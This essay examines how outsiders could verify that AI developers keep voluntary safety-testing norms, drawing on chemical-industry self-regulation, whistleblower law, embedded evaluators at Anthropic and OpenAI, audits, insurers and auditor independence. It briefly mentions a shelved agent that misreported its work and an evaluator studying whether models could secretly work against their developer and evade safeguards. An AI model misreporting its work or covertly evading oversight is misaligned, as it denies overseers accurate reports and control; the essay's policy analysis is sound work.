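The chemical industry has a longer record, and studies of it have a comparison group, which studies of AI lack. After a 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, chemical companies drew up a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in the late 1980s. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbours, but for more than a decade they did not need outside certification that they were doing so.

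American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, so researchers could compare members with non-members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared plants over a longer period and accounted for differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. It estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

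In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating that joining cut the likelihood of one by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and make the news, whereas extra emissions mostly harm people downwind who may never know about them.

If that explanation is right, voluntary norms should work best on faults that customers notice and worst on dangers to outsiders. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the first prediction, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. A three-day test that leaves hospitals exposed to hackers is more like a chemical plant's emissions, because the danger falls on outsiders. The comparison is imperfect, since a chemical plant emits the same few substances every year and regulators know how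 to measure them. But it suggests that someone must be able to check whether companies follow norms that protect outsiders.

### Who could find out about a three-day test

Suppose a developer says it tests every model for thirty days but stops after three days. Several kinds of people might discover this, and they differ in what they could do about it.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can compel |
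|---|---|---|
| Employees | Whatever their jobs expose them to, including cancelled tests and internal messages | Nothing directly, but they can alert officials or the press |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, records and unreleased models, as far as their agreement allows | Nothing, but they can publish |
| Licensed auditors | The records that a law or contract entitles them to | Changes, if the developer needs their approval |
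| Insurers | Answers to their questions before they sell a policy | Better precautions, as a condition of cover |
| Investors | Public filings, and more if they have a seat on the board | A change of directors, if enough of them agree |
| Large customers | What their contracts entitle them to | Specific tests, if the developer wants the sale |

### Employees who speak out

Employees are often the first to know when a developer breaks these norms. Staff and testers told newspapers that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o and o3. Employees may also know things that the records don't show, such as that a manager told the team to stop looking for problems.

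SB 53 protects some of these people in California. If an employee's job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, the developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe what they report, and reports it to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

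An employee who revealed that the company had broken its own thirty-day rule would have a good claim to protection under SB 53 if the rule was in the company's safety framework, because breaking the framework violates the statute. If the framework said only "as long as we consider appropriate", she would have to show that she reasonably believed the short test posed a catastrophic danger. SB 53's whistleblower protections wouldn't cover a salesperson who happened to see the test schedule, and they don't protect anyone for going straight to a newspaper. New York dropped whistleblower protections from its own law before passing it. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to reports of violations of the Act.

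Legal protection may not be enough to make employees feel safe raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise a former employer. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 without a good public explanation. The dismissals may have had nothing to do with anyone speaking out, but when a company doesn't give its reasons, colleagues thinking of raising a concern may assume it was retaliating.

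### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator who works outside the company risks less by being frank, but in the past, few evaluators had enough access to report much. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an early post from the blog AI Lab Watch, said that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic carried out the pledge in Dario Amodei's September essay. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the company gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

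METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then describe in general terms what it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains. This is an improvement on METR's review of part of an Anthropic risk report earlier in the year. That report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the reviewers hadn't judged whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

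The most important result of METR's deeper access so far is its investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the pace had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the report's findings put Anthropic past a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz gives these details in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and points out that the published version of the report omits the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down.

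METR therefore told the public something important that outsiders couldn't have established. But it had to withhold some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk, so readers can't fully check its reasoning. The arrangement also doesn't oblige Anthropic to act on METR's findings.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people can't audit a frontier developer. They would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also have a regulator behind them that can order a bank to change its practices, and METR doesn't.

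### OpenAI's pilot

Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
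- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training.

The assessors can get unfinished models, source code and training data when an assessment needs them. They can therefore learn much more about training than they could from a system card. An assessor who can see a reinforcement learning run in progress might catch a faulty reward before it shapes the finished model.

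But they have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Under Apollo's terms, assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

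Whether employees can speak without their employer's knowledge matters for checking a norm about testing. Records can show that a test lasted three days, but a tester's request for thirty is more likely to come up in conversation. She may not mention it if her employer knows about the conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has a fair case for starting small. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, and both sides may learn from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to a different and weaker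 commitment, the White House Accord.

### The White House Accord and the audit laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

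An outside auditor could improve on the White House commitments of 2023, which had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them. How much the auditor adds will depend on who appoints it and whether anyone outside the company reads its report. If a developer could hire its own auditor and keep the findings private, the public would learn nothing from the audit about whether the developer had kept its commitments.

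State legislators have tried to give auditing more force. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's audit law, SB 315, with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws in force or due to take effect. Audits complement a duty to follow a published framework, because an auditor can compare the framework with the company's records. They are less useful when the framework is vague, because an auditor could check a promise of thirty days of testing far more easily than a promise of "appropriate" testing.

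Two California proposals of 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 was more modest: it would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct by auditors. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would use federally licensed assessors for the largest developers.

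### An industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would test frontier models itself. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the new body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, only models that passed them could be sold in the United States.

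The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably. Amodei agreed with the aim but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). That is the latest reported step, although Hassabis had wanted the body running by the end of the year.

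During the voluntary phase, the body could run its own tests on the three-day developer's model for up to 30 days, but only if the developer took part. If it didn't, a hospital could ask why a rival's model had been through these tests and the developer's hadn't. Hassabis expected companies to want the prestige of being tested.

FINRA can fine and expel brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Responsible Care had no comparable penalties in its early years, and a body that a developer can leave without losing anything would be in much the same position. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Hassabis's plan is partly consistent with this conclusion, since it eventually relies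 on the government to make the tests compulsory.

### Insurers, investors and customers

Insurers could reward careful testing without any new institution. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and believes that thirty days of extra tests would lower the chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The tests would cut the insurer's expected payout by $5 million, so it could lower the developer's premium by up to that amount in return for running them. If the tests cost $3 million, the developer would gain from any discount larger than that.

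The discount reflects only losses the insurer would have to pay for. If patients can't prove that the missing tests caused their injuries, neither the insurer nor the developer saves money by preventing those injuries. Insurers also know little about how often new models fail, and Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Investors may also press for longer tests if a disaster would ruin the company, or for shorter ones if a rival is about to take its customers. Their most useful contribution may be indirect, since they can sue a listed company that misleads them about its testing.

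A large customer, such as a hospital chain, could write thirty days of testing into its contract, with a right to see the records and cancel. A single clinic would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. Even the hospital chain would mostly ask for tests that protect its own patients. It has little reason to pay for tests meant to keep the model from helping someone attack a different hospital.

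### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Even a capable checker may be of little use if it depends on the company it checks. The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment there. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited began to pollute less.

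Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and receive no funding from it. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But both companies still choose their evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back, or invited by other developers, has a reason to be lenient even if nobody pays it. A common fund that also assigned evaluators to developers would reduce that pressure further.

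Who chooses which tests to check can matter more than how many are checked. Suppose a developer has run 200 safety tests on a model and mishandled five of them. If six evaluators have time to check only 20, chosen at random, they have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. Checking 40 would raise the chance to about 68%. If the developer chooses which tests they check, it can leave out those five and reduce the chance to zero in either case. A small team can therefore deter carelessness as long as the company can't predict where it will look, which partly answers Krell's objection. The importance of who chooses also explains why critics worry about the narrow scopes at OpenAI.

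Evaluators differ most in their right to publish. In Anthropic's scheme, those in the top and middle tiers may publish without permission, though the middle tier sees less. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish the results. A company might have legitimate reasons to refuse consent, since a report on biological weapons could teach people how to make them. But it could also refuse in order to hide an embarrassing result, and readers who see only the approved reports can't tell how many were withheld.

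Very little of what the public needs to know about a test's length is secret. An evaluator could report that the developer stopped testing after three days, that its own staff had planned thirty, and that eleven planned tests never ran, without revealing anything about the model's architecture or how to misuse it.
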